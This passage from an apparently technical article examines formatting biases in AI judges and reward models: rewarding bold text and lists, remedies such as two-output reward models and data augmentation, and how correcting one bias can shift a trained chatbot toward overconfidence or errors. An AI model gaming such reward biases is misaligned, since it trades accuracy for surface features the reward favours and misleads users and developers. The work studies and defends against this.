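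These results are consistent with skimming but don't show that anyone skimmed. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback from complete answers, and the first halves of those answers still worked nearly as well as the full answers. The beginning of an answer can predict a careful judge's choice because quality tends to be similar throughout. For example, if the first sentence is based on a misunderstanding of the question, the rest of the answer is rarely good.

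Truncation also preserves much of what a skimming rater would use. If an answer has bullets throughout, its first half has bullets too, and cutting both answers by the same percentage leaves the longer one longer. A reward model could learn from length and layout as easily as before, so the experiment can't show whether it learned from the content at the beginning of the answers or from their appearance.

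The finding makes one defence of skimming more plausible. If the first half of an answer usually leads to the same choice as the whole, a rater who stops there will often give the same label as one who reads it all. The exceptions are answers that go wrong later, such as a sound plan with a dangerous final step. A reward model could learn nothing about these exceptions and still have high average accuracy on a benchmark.

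Researchers could test for skimming by collecting labels for the same answers from ordinary raters and from people required to read to the end. If the ordinary raters skim, the first half of each answer should predict their labels better than it predicts the full readers' labels.

### Remedies for AI judges

The surest way to stop a judge from rewarding layout is to convert both answers to the same format before judging them. Soumik recommends either doing this or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but tested neither. Conversion would also hide real advantages, such as a table that makes ten prices easy to compare.

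Showing each pair in both orders, a common remedy for other biases, does little to reduce the preference for markdown. It changed the judges' preference scores by at most 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. Like a vote among hurried raters, a majority vote among several judges keeps any bias that most of them share. Four of Soumik's five judges clearly favoured markdown, so most panels of them would too.

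Asking for step-by-step analysis helped the most, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose markdown four times out of five. Some labels sold as human may come from a chatbot whose instructions developers can't choose.

### Remedies for reward models

Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with bold text or lists from the training data, which removed 57% of it. The reward model trained on the rest no longer favoured either feature, but its accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on the harder chat questions in RewardBench and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety questions.

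Their alternative keeps the data and gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting. During training, the sum of the two has to predict the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q(A) + f(A) − q(B) − f(B))

Here q is the quality score and f is the formatting score. A second term in the loss pushes q's correlation with the number of bold phrases or list items towards zero, and pushes f's correlation with that number up. This is meant to make f capture the raters' preference for formatting, so that the developer can discard f and train the chatbot on q alone.

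Bold text was so rare that many batches of training data had none, which made the correlation unreliable. The researchers grouped pairs with bold text together and skipped the second term for batches without any. With these changes, the model chose bold in 50.5% of matched pairs and lists in 53%, down from 89% and 92.5%. Its accuracy on RewardBench stayed within about two percentage points of the original or improved.

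To train the reward model against an unwanted feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, kept the original label, and added the new pairs to the training data. This reduced the reward model's disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vague answers and 17.1 for jargon, but for structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Before this training, the reward model had favoured structured answers about as often as people did, so by this standard there was no bias to correct.

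The same objection applies to the two-output model. Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the right answer for matched pairs, but if readers find a bulleted repair guide easier to follow, a good reward model should score it higher.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tries a more selective approach. It takes two answers to one question, pairs them with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. This teaches the reward model that bullets can't make up for irrelevant content. But the model could still score the bulleted answer higher when both answers are relevant, as they usually are in preference tasks.

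### When a correction moves the problem

Training a model against some biases can also strengthen another. OffsetBias, in the first table of this section, is a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce several biases, not including formatting. It chose bold text 77.5% of the time, down from 95.5% for FsfairX, but it chose lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5%.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, published in May 2026, researchers trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and corrected the reward for length by subtracting either 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. When the model trained without the length penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed, so the penalty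 caused both effects.

A simplified example shows how the same thing could happen with lists. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in three ways, and the reward model scores the accurate plain answer 1.0, an equally accurate bulleted one 1.4, and an overconfident one with a mistake 1.2. Training favours the bulleted answer. The developer notices and subtracts 0.4 for bullets, so the first two answers now tie, as they should. But the overconfident answer now scores highest, so training shifts towards it.

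A test that compared only bulleted and plain answers would make the correction look completely successful. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or makes the chatbot worse, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Telling them apart requires knowing what the chatbot will write after training on the corrected reward.

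The same paper reviewed 30 published remedies for biases in preference learning and found too little reported evidence to show that any of them worked, though some may well have. To find out, developers would have to train chatbots on the corrected rewards and check the new answers for changes in accuracy and in features the correction did not target. The paper recommends doing this with at least two starting models and measuring length, confidence and flattery. For a correction aimed at lists, it would make sense to count headers and bold text as well.
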